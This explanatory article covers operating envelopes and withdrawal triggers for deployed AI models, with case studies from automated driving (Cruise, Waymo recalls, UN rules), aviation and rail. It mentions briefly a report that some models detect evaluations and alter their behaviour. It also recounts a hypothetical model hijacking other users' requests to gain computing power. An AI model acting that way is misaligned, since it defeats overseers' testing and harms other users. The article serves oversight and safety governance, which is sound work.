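# Setting in advance the operating limits that trigger withdrawal of a deployed AI model

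## What is an operating envelope, and what does it mean to withdraw a model?

An operating envelope is the approved set of conditions of use and limits on behaviour within which an AI model may stay in service. Before the model goes live, the organisation that runs it writes down the envelope and a set of triggers. Each trigger is a rule that specifies an observation and the response it requires. The most severe response is withdrawal, which means taking the model out of service for all its users, either temporarily or permanently. Nuclear reactors and stock exchanges have worked under similar rules for decades, but the practice is new for AI models. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) set out a framework for pulling back models already in use and found very little public work on the subject.

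### What a provider puts into service

A language model is a large file of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. A provider runs the model on servers and sells access through a product such as a chat app, or through an API, an interface that other companies' software can call. The provider also decides how long the model reasons before it answers, what instructions (the system prompt) precede every conversation, which filters check the output and which tools the model can call. A deployed model is all of this together, and changing any part can change how it behaves.

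Providers make such changes often. OpenAI sells many of its models under dated names that a customer can "pin", alongside general names that it re-points to newer versions. OpenAI's *Changelog* records four updates to the model behind one general name, chat-latest, between late June and late November 2026. A post on the company's developer forum, *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*, quotes OpenAI's 2023 explanation that customers can pin an old version because a new one may improve on most measures and still get worse at some tasks. A model's behaviour can also change under a fixed name. In September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI repaired an image-encoding fault that had degraded both models. Their results on visual tasks improved, and the company advised affected customers to run their evaluations again.

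Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a longer episode. In March and April 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made three changes to its coding assistant, none of them to a model's weights. It lowered the default reasoning effort, and it added a line to the system prompt that capped the length of answers. It also released a speed improvement with a bug that discarded the model's earlier reasoning at every later turn once a session had been idle for over an hour. Human and automated code review, unit tests and end-to-end tests all missed the bug. Weeks of internal testing showed no regression from the prompt line, and only a broader set of evaluations, run after release, found a 3% drop. Users had been complaining since early March, but the company at first found it hard to distinguish their complaints from normal variation in feedback. It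 had reversed or fixed all three changes by 20 April.

Tests before release are therefore weaker evidence than they look, partly because they don't cover all the conditions a model will meet. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) states that success in offline tests does not imply safe behaviour under production load, or on tasks that the tests did not represent. O'Brien and colleagues add that some harms arise only when a model meets other systems or people determined to misuse it, that others take time to develop, and that outsiders can make a released model more capable than the one its testers examined, for instance by connecting it to tools. Over months, a model's inputs, its outputs, or the relation between inputs and correct outputs can also change.

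Pre-deployment tests often do not reliably predict real-world performance, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release for the same report, adds that some models can now distinguish an evaluation from real use and alter their behaviour accordingly. A staged release helps with much of this. The provider gives a new version to a small share of users first and widens access only if measurements hold up, but somebody still has to know which measurements would count against the model.

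### Limits on conditions and limits on behaviour

Much of the vocabulary comes from automated driving. Makers of self-driving systems state an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions they designed a system to work in. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) proposed that developers do the same for AI systems generally. Khlaaf argued that without a defined envelope nobody can evaluate the safety of a general-purpose model, because it has too many possible applications, each with its own risks. Panelists at a 2026 congress of automotive engineers similarly concluded from practice that systems with clear boundaries are generally easier to validate and govern (*Embodied AI in Action*, 2026).

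An operating envelope limits the conditions in which a model is used and how it behaves. The limits on conditions cover who may use the model, for what purpose, and with which tools and permissions. The limits on behaviour cover what the model may do under those conditions and how often it may fail.

Not every source treats the two together. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) assesses the conditions (use case, data, customers, jurisdiction, consequences of failure) as one of four separate axes. *AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026) puts both kinds in a single record, called an Agent Operating Envelope. It lists the actions an AI agent may and may not take, the approvals it needs, the accounts, data and tools it can access, the resources it may use, how long its mandate lasts, and what will cause the organisation to revoke that mandate. In the paper's fictional example,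 a bank's assistant may freely read a client's accounts within its scope but needs the client's approval for every payment. The paper points out that the same language model can support a read-only assistant or an agent that changes records, so an evaluation of the model alone cannot justify either. The method is a proposal, and nobody has yet shown that it improves decisions.

A simpler invented case shows the difference. A retailer runs an AI assistant that handles 10,000 refund sessions a day. Under the approved conditions, the assistant serves only the retailer's own customers, handles only refund requests, and uses only two tools, one to look up orders and one to pay refunds. The limit on behaviour is at most one unauthorised refund (one that the retailer's policy does not allow) per 10,000 sessions.

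The assistant can breach one kind of limit while staying within the other. Suppose a manager in another department connects it to the retailer's supplier accounts, where it processes credits without mistakes. Nobody approved this use, and the assistant's record with refunds is poor evidence of how it will perform there. Or suppose the customers, purpose and tools all stay as approved, but after an update the assistant starts paying five unauthorised refunds in every 10,000 sessions, which a check on permissions would not detect.

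A request from outside the envelope is not in itself a breach. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* says an agent should recognise such a request and then halt, refuse or escalate it. If a customer asks the refund assistant for tax advice and it declines, it has stayed within the envelope.

### Withdrawal and its neighbours

An organisation that finds a breach has several responses open to it, and withdrawal, whether temporary or permanent, is the most disruptive.

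| Response | What remains in service | In the retail example |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction | The same version, with fewer users, tools or permitted uses | The assistant loses the payment tool and only drafts refunds for a clerk |
| Rollback | An earlier version | The retailer restores last month's version |
| Suspension (temporary withdrawal) | The fallback, until the model meets its return condition | Clerks handle every refund while engineers look for the fault |
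| Permanent withdrawal | The fallback or a different system | The retailer closes the assistant for good |

The fallback is whatever serves users after the model is withdrawn. The return condition is what the organisation must show before the model returns to service. EU law uses some of these terms more narrowly. In the AI Act, withdrawal means preventing a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, while recall means taking back or disabling a system that deployers already have.

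O'Brien and colleagues sort the possible responses into five groups. Four are restrictions on particular users, how often users may call the model, its capabilities and its permitted uses. The fifth is shutdown, which ranges from removing the model from the market to destroying it. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes a similar progression for providers, from slowing access to suspending one customer, retiring a version and closing the whole platform. Suspending one customer counts as a restriction because everyone else can still use the model. On a smaller scale, OpenAI runs checks on its GPT-6 Astra model that can stop a single conversation for review.

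Rollback is attractive because it keeps the service running, but it depends on the earlier version being sound. In a hypothetical scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a developer discovers that its model has been hijacking other users' requests to gain computing power, and refuses to restore any earlier model until it knows whether the older models could do the same. Rollback also does not undo irreversible effects outside the system, as *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* notes. If the assistant has paid out refunds, the retailer loses that money unless it has some way to recover it.

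Most models leave service for reasons unrelated to any breach. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* says the company retires old models to free capacity for new ones, gives at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models and has committed to preserving the weights. On 30 September 2026, for example, it announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but may retire previews with about two weeks' notice. These periods apply "unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline". That exception allows withdrawal after a breach, but it is not a trigger because it does not specify an observation that would require withdrawal.

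Retirement can also be partial. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, but eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT* (2026) reported that the company had announced no change to the API at that time. An organisation that writes a trigger has to specify which services the trigger covers.

Deciding not to release a model is different from withdrawing one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that developers' safety policies include conditions for halting deployment plans if dangerous capabilities emerge before safeguards are ready. Such a halt can be expensive for the developer, but nobody needs a fallback because no customer has built anything on the model yet.

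### Two ways for a trigger to fail

A false trigger fires while the model is still within its operating envelope. A missed breach occurs when the model leaves the envelope and no trigger fires in time. Any trigger based on imperfect measurement risks both errors, and reducing one risk usually increases the other.

Suppose the retailer treats its limit as a long-run rate and suspends the assistant after any day with two or more unauthorised refunds. If the true rate is exactly the permitted one in 10,000, and errors are independent of each other, chance alone will trigger a suspension on about 26% of days, or nearly twice a week. If the true rate has doubled, the rule will fail to trigger on about 41% of days. Raising the threshold to three refunds cuts false triggers to about 8% of days, but the rule then misses the doubled rate on about 68% of days.

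O'Brien and colleagues warn that frequent false alarms teach staff to ignore alarms and that withdrawing a sound model harms both users and the developer, but that setting the threshold too high could allow a catastrophe. They suggest low thresholds for mild responses, such as filtering outputs, and high thresholds for shutdown. That seems sensible, though it depends on a mild response containing the problem while the evidence builds up.

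### Why fix the limits beforehand

If the retailer instead judged each case as it arose, the people judging would by then have a good deal to lose. O'Brien and colleagues list what a developer risks by pulling a model: income during the outage, customers who move to a competitor, its reputation when other firms' applications break, and legal claims if its contracts do not allow for the interruption. Less cautious rivals may also carry on selling. They argue that these pressures can lead a developer to set too high a bar for acting.

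Users' reliance on a model also discourages withdrawal, and it grows with time. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay within 16 hours and Meta pulled its science model Galactica within three days, but O'Brien and colleagues observe that hardly anyone had come to depend on either. They worry that companies will be slower once a model is built into many other products. Two early cases cannot prove that, but the attachment to GPT-4o suggests how strongly users can resist a withdrawal. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* describes a passionate movement to keep the model, and one critic who thought the movement was a symptom of how good the model had become at pleasing people.

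Sunk effort is probably another disincentive to withdrawing a model. A team that has spent a year building and defending an assistant will tend to see one more patch as the reasonable next step. This is a guess from ordinary experience of organisations, and O'Brien and colleagues do not include it in their list of disincentives.

Settling the rules early also allows a faster response. O'Brien and colleagues cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in under an hour in 2012 because of a software fault. In their scenario of the hijacked requests, the chief executive is asleep when the trouble starts, and the head of the security team can shut the model down only because a playbook already grants the authority. Early rules also give customers time to prepare. A hospital or power company that knows its provider may suspend a model can arrange a fallback, and an unplanned shutdown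 there could itself cause deaths.

O'Brien and colleagues accept that nobody can foresee every way a model will go wrong, so they want people to be able to act even when no preset threshold has been crossed. On that view, a written limit sets when the organisation must act but leaves it free to act sooner. Cuneo and colleagues' method has a similar asymmetry, in that a protective response may narrow or suspend an agent's activity, but any expansion requires a new decision.

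## How do self-driving cars define where they may operate, and what happens at the limit?

Makers of automated vehicles have used written operating limits for about a decade. The term operational design domain (ODD) comes from J3016, a standard from the engineering association SAE International that sorts driving automation into levels. A system's ODD is the set of conditions engineers designed it for, including restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, and road or traffic features that must be present or absent.

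J3016 does not specify what an ODD statement should list. PAS 1883 (British Standards Institution, 2020) and the international standard ISO 34503 (2023) supply a common set of headings. Scenery includes the type of road, junctions, lane markings, tunnels, and temporary structures such as roadworks. Environmental conditions cover weather, light, airborne particles such as smoke, and connectivity. Dynamic elements cover other traffic and the vehicle's own speed.

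An ODD statement for an imaginary motorway system might look like this:

| Attribute | Permitted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Road type | Motorways with a barrier between the two directions | All other roads, slip roads, toll plazas |
| Temporary structures | None | Roadworks, closed lanes |
| Rainfall | Up to 5 mm an hour | Heavier rain, snow, standing water |
| Light | Daylight, and night on lit stretches | Night on unlit stretches |
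| Traffic | Cars, lorries, motorcycles | Pedestrians or cyclists on the road, police directing traffic by hand |
| Speed | Up to 130 km/h when dry, 80 km/h in rain | Anything faster |

Some limits depend on others. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) separates the list of parameters and their ranges from the relations between them, such as the way an aircraft's landing speed depends on the weather. The reduced speed limit in rain is a relation of this kind. A car that brakes at 5 m/s² needs about 130 metres to stop from 130 km/h, even if it starts braking instantly. If spray cuts its sensor range to 60 metres, it must be travelling at about 88 km/h or less to stop within that range, or about 80 km/h or less if braking starts half a second late.

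The statement of the operational design domain (ODD) also needs a rule for unlisted conditions. If they count as permitted, the car is allowed to drive in an ash cloud or through a street parade unless the statement excludes them. If they count as excluded, the car may have to stop very often, because no list is complete.

In California an ODD is also a permit condition. The robotaxi company Waymo may deploy its driverless cars only within a domain that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles has approved. According to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004*, the department approved a larger domain on 21 November 2025, adding areas that include San Diego and Sacramento.

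### How one car leaves its domain

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets exact times and speeds for when a car reaches its limit. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car along a motorway while the driver does something else. The first version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, which made the system mainly a traffic jam assistant, according to the Dutch vehicle authority (RDW's *ALKS*). The 01 series of amendments, in force since January 2023, raised the cap to 130 km/h and permitted lane changes. That series has since been supplemented, and GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle rules, lists another supplement that a UN working party sent to a vote in June 2026. The figures below come from the 01 series.

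The driver can switch the system on only when several conditions hold, including a suitable road, a belted driver in the seat, acceptable weather and a successful self-check. If any of these fails, for example because a car travelling at 130 km/h runs into heavier rain than its operational design domain (ODD) permits, the system must immediately issue a transition demand, which is a request that the driver take over. The system also monitors whether the driver is able to respond. It looks for at least two signs, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, within the last 30 seconds. If it can't find them, it gives a warning, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it issues a transition demand.

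The demand combines a light with a sound or vibration, and anything unrelated to driving disappears from the car's own screens. Within four seconds, the warning escalates and must include vibration. Meanwhile, the system keeps driving and may slow the car, but normally may not stop it yet.

If the driver does not respond, the system begins a minimum risk manoeuvre no sooner than ten seconds after the demand starts, although it may begin at once after a severe fault. It switches on the hazard lights, aims to brake no harder than 4 m/s², and stops the car in the safest place it can reach. A system that drives faster than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes to get there. The system then switches itself off, and the driver cannot reactivate it until the next engine start.

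At a steady 130 km/h the car covers about 360 metres in those ten seconds. Braking at 4 m/s² then takes another 9 seconds and 163 metres, so a car whose driver never responds travels more than half a kilometre after the demand begins. For an event known in advance, such as the end of the motorway, the system must issue the demand early enough for the car to stop before reaching it.

Roadworks and sudden storms are harder, because the system can issue the demand only once it has detected them. If it detects roadworks 200 metres ahead at 130 km/h, the car will reach them in about five and a half seconds unless it slows, and the system will still be in control. The United Nations regulation therefore also requires an active system to be able to stop for a blocked lane at any speed it operates at. More generally, an ODD's writers have to set its limits well inside the conditions that the system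 can handle. The safety margin is the distance between the limit and the point at which serious harm becomes likely, and the car uses up some of it during every handover.

A robotaxi has no driver to take over, so it has to reach what J3016 calls a minimal risk condition on its own. This is a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. How much it lowers the risk depends on where the car stops and how many others stop with it. One stopped car is a small obstruction, but a storm or a power cut can stop many at once. In mid-November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service after several cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). The company had also had to take cars off the road during a blackout in the city, according to eWeek's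 *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*.

### Cruise, October 2023

A car's attempt to reach safety can also injure somebody. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and, as designed, pulled the car over to clear the road, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7 mph.

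When a single car reaches a minimal risk condition, the rest of the fleet keeps operating. People at the company or a regulator decide whether to withdraw the fleet. They have good reason to consider the whole fleet even after one crash, because the cars run the same software and probably share any fault found in one of them.

The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless operation on 24 October, 22 days after the crash. Two days later Cruise stopped its driverless service in every city. In November it recalled the software in 950 cars and updated it so that a car would stay stationary after a crash of this kind. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, and Cruise never restarted the driverless service.

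The delay depended a good deal on what the regulators knew. According to the DMV's suspension order, the video Cruise showed DMV officials the day after the crash ended at the car's first stop, and they learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise replied that it had shown them the full video. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that Cruise staff had tried to play regulators the whole recording, but that poor internet connections had probably kept some of them from seeing it properly. The firm said that staff who knew about the dragging did not mention it. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first crash reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. In 2024 it agreed to a $1.5 million civil penalty over those reports, and later that year to a $500,000 criminal fine for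 submitting a false report.

A limit written beforehand triggered the withdrawal only in a loose sense. California's regulations already allowed the DMV to suspend a permit if it judged a company's vehicles unsafe or found that the company had misrepresented safety information. The first ground depends on judgement and contains no number. The second is closer to a question of fact, but it concerns the company's conduct rather than the car's. Better drafting of the limit would not have solved another problem, which was that the company that would lose its permit held the video. A trigger that a regulator is to enforce therefore needs a reporting duty that gets the evidence to the regulator.

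### Waymo's recalls and pauses, 2025 and 2026

In American vehicle law, a recall is a formal notice that a product has a safety defect, and it requires the company to fix it. A company can often fix software remotely, sometimes before it files the notice, so a recall does not necessarily take any car out of service. In May 2025, for example, Waymo recalled the software of 1,212 vehicles over low-speed collisions with gates and chains, months after it had updated the software. Waymo had issued five more recalls by the end of November 2026.

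| Fault and date of recall | Vehicles | First response | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving past stopped school buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | Software fix, from six weeks after the first known event | The same fix |
| Driving into flooded roads, May 2026 | 3,791 | Restriction on the day of the incident | Narrower scope of operation, with a final fix in development |
| Driving into freeway roadworks, June 2026 | 3,871 | Restriction of freeway driving | Software update |
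| Entering closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | State ban, and a restriction by Waymo in all its markets | No freeway driving, with a final fix in development |
| Failing to stay stopped for police hand signals, November 2026 | 4,488 | Software fix before the recall | The same fix |

Waymo's filings on the school buses, the floods and the freeway roadworks each contain a chronology, but the company doesn't name a preset limit that triggered its response in any of them. Waymo may well have such limits internally, but in the filings its staff review recent events and decide what to do.

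The school bus case shows how long that can take. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the fault appeared with a software release of 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The release changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus now calculated that they were in its way, and drove on while its stop arm was still out. Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. In October engineers traced the fault while analysing a rise in the rate of such events. The company's Field Safety Committee approved an urgent fix on 30 October, and the cars received it between 5 and 17 November. By then Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

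Since Waymo was tracking the rate of these events, it could have set in advance a rate at which it would, for example, keep its cars away from school routes until it found the cause. The filing contains no such rate. Waymo's Safety Board had information on how often human drivers illegally pass school buses when it decided on the recall on 2 December. Comparing the cars with human drivers is sensible, but a board that first does so after the event is choosing its standard already knowing the result.

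The fix may not have been enough. NHTSA opened an inquiry into it on 6 November 2026, covering 2,895 vehicles. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents happened after the date Waymo gave for finishing the update.

Waymo responded much faster to flooding. On 20 April 2026 an empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected flood water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down, and carried on. The same day, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company "modified the approved scope of operation" to exclude conditions with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads, using weather controls and changes to the cars' maps. A written ODD is useful here even without a trigger, because the operator can shrink the domain within hours while engineers look for a repair. The April restriction dealt with higher-speed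 roads, and seven months later flooded streets in San Francisco still halted the service there.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives Waymo's account of how it twice restricted freeway driving after its cars entered roadworks. In six events in Phoenix in April, cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks. Waymo's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how the cars learned of closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction, and the committee restricted freeway driving again the next day. Waymo began installing new software on 16 June and resumed freeway operations on 25 June.

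Waymo recorded eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and then three on 9 November (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). In one, a Waymo car tried to overtake highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November the DMV barred the company's driverless cars from California's freeways, and Waymo suspended commercial freeway rides in every other market as well (ABC News, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, 2026). *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reported the two recalls ten days later.

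The DMV based its ban on a finding that repeated incursions into active construction zones posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". Like the standard applied to Cruise, this one relies on officials' judgment and sets no number or rate of incidents. If Waymo had adopted a stricter rule in June, committing to suspend freeway service after any further entry into a closed lane, the first incident of the autumn would have triggered the suspension, perhaps five weeks before the state's ban. Whether that would have been a good rule depends on how many freeway miles the cars had driven and how human drivers do at the same closures. None of the eleven incidents caused a collision or an injury. Waymo also says that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and if that is right, sending passengers back to human drivers carries a safety risk too.

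The conditions for return have a similar gap. Waymo returned to freeways in June based on a repair, and its filing gives no measured test, such as driving a set distance with a safety driver on board without entering a closed lane. California will lift its ban when Waymo demonstrates "effective corrective actions", which does not specify what would count. The state has sometimes returned a permit with conditions. A Pony.ai car hit barriers after a software error shut down its automated system, and the company recalled three vehicles. A California State Assembly document records that the DMV reinstated Pony.ai's permit in 2022 but required a safety driver.

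Apart from the pauses in San Francisco, all of Waymo's responses were restrictions or repairs, and its cars kept carrying passengers on city streets, while Cruise lost its whole driverless service. Waymo could divide its operating domain into parts, and its faults were mostly confined to one part. Cruise's fault was in how a car behaved after a crash, which could happen on any street, and by late October its regulator no longer trusted the company's statements.

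### The new United Nations rules

On 24 June 2026 the UN forum that harmonises vehicle rules adopted its first regulation for fully driverless systems, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. The regulation, number 185, covers vehicles from small shuttles to heavy lorries. It is not yet in force and cannot take effect before late December 2026, because the 1958 agreement on which it rests gives countries six months to object after they receive notice of a new regulation. The forum also adopted a parallel global technical regulation under a separate agreement whose members include the United States.

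Manufacturers will need an audited safety management system that covers the vehicle's whole life. They must also present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. After approval, they must monitor the vehicles' performance continuously and report on it so that authorities can assess how the vehicles behave in real traffic (UN News, 2026).

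According to the minutes of a March 2026 session, reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs, one of the drafting group's chairs said the drafts rely more on the management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. Regulation 157 could specify ten seconds and 4 m/s² because it deals with one function on one type of road. For a system that drives everywhere, the drafters leave more of the detail to each manufacturer's safety case. The reporting duty addresses part of what went wrong with Cruise, since the authorities would routinely receive evidence. It does not by itself settle how bad the reported figures must be before a fleet has to stop. The FIA, the international motoring federation, calls the rules the beginning of an evolving framework in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) and warns against treating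 them as a validation of the technology.

### Failing inside the domain

An operational design domain (ODD) limits the conditions in which a car may drive, not how it behaves, and several of the worst failures happened in approved conditions. The Cruise car was on an ordinary city street. The Waymo cars that passed school buses were on the kind of street where the company runs most of its service, and nobody would write a city ODD that excluded school buses.

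Even when a condition lies outside the domain, the limit works only if the car recognises the condition and responds properly. Either step can fail on its own. Some of Waymo's cars did not recognise a construction zone. The car in the April flood detected the water but slowed down and kept going.

Two of the recall filings also suggest that the software ranked its aims badly. In the school bus case, it prioritised getting out of another vehicle's way over staying stopped. In the roadworks case, it sometimes prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards over staying out of a closed lane. Each aim is reasonable on its own, so a limit on behaviour has to rank them. "Obey the traffic law" is too crude a ranking because, as the panelists in *Embodied AI in Action* point out, a car may need to cross a double yellow line to avoid a hazard. They want developers to publish how their systems rank such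 principles, which would at least let outsiders check whether stopping for a school bus is near the top.

The list of surroundings is itself incomplete. Christensen and colleagues, who note that Europe's aviation safety agency already applies the ODD to any AI-based system, observe that experts usually write the ODD early in development. At that stage, some of the relations between conditions are almost impossible to define. They instead derive the domain from recorded data. Each recorded condition that belongs to the domain becomes the centre of a bell-shaped function αᵢ, which equals 1 at that point and falls towards 0 with distance. The functions combine into a single score, α(x) = 1 − ∏(1 − αᵢ(x)), and a new condition x counts as inside the domain if its score reaches a threshold. Engineers set the threshold using held-back data and a stated limit on how often good conditions may be wrongly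 excluded, so they decide openly how many false triggers to accept. The method also narrows the functions until every recorded condition known to be outside the domain scores below the threshold. It still depends on correctly labelled records, and it counts a condition far from every record as outside, whether or not the system could have coped.

Even a complete list of allowed conditions would not give the risk of operating within them. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, argues that one failed test of a machine learning system proves little, because such a system will always make some errors, and that only rates over representative cases are informative. For example, if a classifier recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs, its measured accuracy is 94% in a test using mostly cats, 86% in one using mostly dogs, and 90.7% with the actual proportions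 of cats and dogs in Germany. He therefore wants an ODD to state how often each condition occurs as well as which conditions are allowed.

The same arithmetic applies to a fleet. Suppose a car makes one serious error per million kilometres on dry roads and ten in permitted rain. It would average 1.9 errors per million kilometres in a city where 10% of the driving is in rain, and 4.6 in a city where 40% is. Fleets in both cities stay within the same ODD, so a company that wanted to treat them differently would need a limit on the error rate itself, which engineers call a safety performance indicator.

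## Can a general-purpose model have an operating envelope?

The categories in a driving ODD, such as road type and rainfall, don't apply to a chatbot. In the 2023 proposal, a report for the security company Trail of Bits, Khlaaf replaced them with five categories intended to suit any AI system.

Khlaaf criticizes most audits of algorithms for examining a system's general properties and ignoring the conditions of its use. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and have no standard way to approve a "generic" vehicle. Khlaaf thinks it is unproductive to start by evaluating a general model for every conceivable task, which is much harder, and asks for a separate risk assessment for each intended use.

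| Category | What it covers | For the refund assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Application or domain | The field of use, such as health, law or finance | Retail refunds |
| Users and agents | Everyone involved, including end users, data labellers and human overseers | Customers, and clerks who review disputes |
| Vector | The part of the system through which harm can arise | The chat window, the payment tool |
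| Protected characteristics | Age, disability, race, language and others | Customers writing in a second language |
| Assets | What the organisation could lose | The refund budget, customers' order histories |

Assessors work through combinations of these categories and record each hazard with its severity and likelihood. One of Khlaaf's examples is a skin cancer classifier whose training images under-represent darker skin. The domain is health, the vector is training data, the protected characteristic is race, and the effect is a higher risk of missed cancers.

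The method grew out of a 2022 framework in which Khlaaf and four co-authors adapted a US military safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, to language models that write code. Khlaaf later judged that framework's list of hazard sources too general to find hazards systematically, and the ODD categories are meant to fix this. They are therefore closer to a checklist for assessors than to a set of limits. A driving ODD can permit rain up to 5 mm an hour, but Khlaaf's categories only prompt the retailer to consider its customers' languages, and the retailer must decide which to permit. Khlaaf also leaves how to estimate likelihoods to later research.

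### Aviation and rail

European aviation has a more exact definition. *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, a concept paper that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published in March 2024, separates the conditions for a whole system, such as a landing aid (the operational domain), from those for the machine learning component inside it (the ODD). EASA wants both because a description that suits the whole system is usually too coarse for choosing training data. The component's ODD lists operating parameters, the range and distribution of each, and any dependencies between them.

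EASA also uses the term "novelty" for data that the written ODD admits but would have excluded if it had included one more parameter. Suppose the ODD of a runway detector covers distance, angle and daylight, but nobody thought of snow on the runway. A picture of a snowy runway can fall within every listed range, so it will pass a check against the ODD. No rule can check for snow until engineers notice the problem and add the parameter.

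The guidance is still being turned into regulation. EASA opened a consultation on its first regulatory proposal for AI in November 2025, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), by a group that includes researchers at the German Aerospace Center, notes the lack of further guidance for developers on writing an ODD and proposes a standard set of tables.

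*Specification of Operational Design Domain in Rail* (2025), from the German standards body DIN, lists conditions such as weather and track for fully automated trains. DIN warns against using the document for automated systems in general. Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues at the train maker Alstom are more ambitious, arguing in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that all AI applications would benefit from an operational design domain (ODD). Their example is a model that inspects photographs of welds. Its ODD limits the brightness of the image, its rotation (30 degrees either way) and the displacement of the part (5 mm). The two positions are compatible, since the idea of an ODD can carry over to weld inspection even though a list of track conditions cannot. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues add that if changed inputs force engineers to retrain the model, the engineers must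 also revise the ODD, which is slow and expensive.

### Envelopes from data, and envelopes with probabilities

Recorded data can reveal relations between parameters that nobody knows how to write down, but only if those parameters were recorded. The method of Christensen and colleagues scores each new condition by its closeness to recorded ones. Engineers first remove near-duplicates, so that a condition recorded a thousand times counts once. Each remaining record has a bell-shaped function around it, which is wide where other records are close and narrow where the record is isolated, so the derived domain is cautious where data are sparse.

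The group tested the method on an aircraft collision-avoidance system, using 622,110 recorded states for its vertical part and 385,925 for its horizontal part. They already knew the true domains, so they could check the results. More than 99% of the test conditions inside the derived domains were also inside the true ones. But at the calibrated threshold, the method accepted only 59% of the valid conditions in the vertical case and 46% in the horizontal case, because the recorded states never reached large parts of the true domain. The engineers had set the threshold to exclude about 10% of conditions like those already recorded, so the valid conditions it excludes are mainly unusual ones.

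The usual shortcut, drawing the tightest convex boundary around all the records, errs in the other direction. When the group cut a region out of the vertical domain, the convex boundary wrongly accepted 54.7% of test points from that region. The new method accepted 4.2%, or 0.55% when given examples of the excluded region. Christensen and colleagues stress that a derived domain shows where data are dense, not where operation is safe. If aircraft had often flown in a dangerous condition, the method would include that condition unless someone had labelled it as excluded.

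Wiesbrock wants an ODD to state how often each condition occurs. The method starts from a structured list of what can occur, such as the tracks, signals and weather that an automated train might meet. The list divides all situations into classes, and each class gets a probability. There are too many combinations to write out by hand, so the engineer supplies the overall frequency of each attribute and a formula for any dependence between attributes (fewer pedestrians on rainy days, for example), and an algorithm computes the rest.

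Testers then draw cases at random according to these probabilities, and can calculate how many they need. If p₀ is the failure rate at the limit and p is the lower rate they expect, the number of cases is

n ≥ (z₁₋α √(p(1−p)) + z₁₋β √(p₀(1−p₀)))² / (p − p₀)²

Here α is the accepted chance of rejecting a system that fails at rate p, β is the accepted chance of passing one that fails at rate p₀, and the z values are the matching points on the normal distribution. For the refund assistant, p₀ is 1 in 10,000. If the retailer expects a failure rate half that high and accepts a 5% chance of each error, it needs about 315,000 representative sessions, or a month of traffic.

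### Three things to monitor

An organisation also needs to check the envelope while the model runs. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, separate three kinds of monitor that different research communities developed on their own:

- An ODD monitor compares the operating conditions with written rules, often using sensors that the model itself does not use.
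- An out-of-distribution monitor checks whether an input is unlike the training data.
- An out-of-model-scope monitor looks for signs of a mistake in the model's internal states or outputs.

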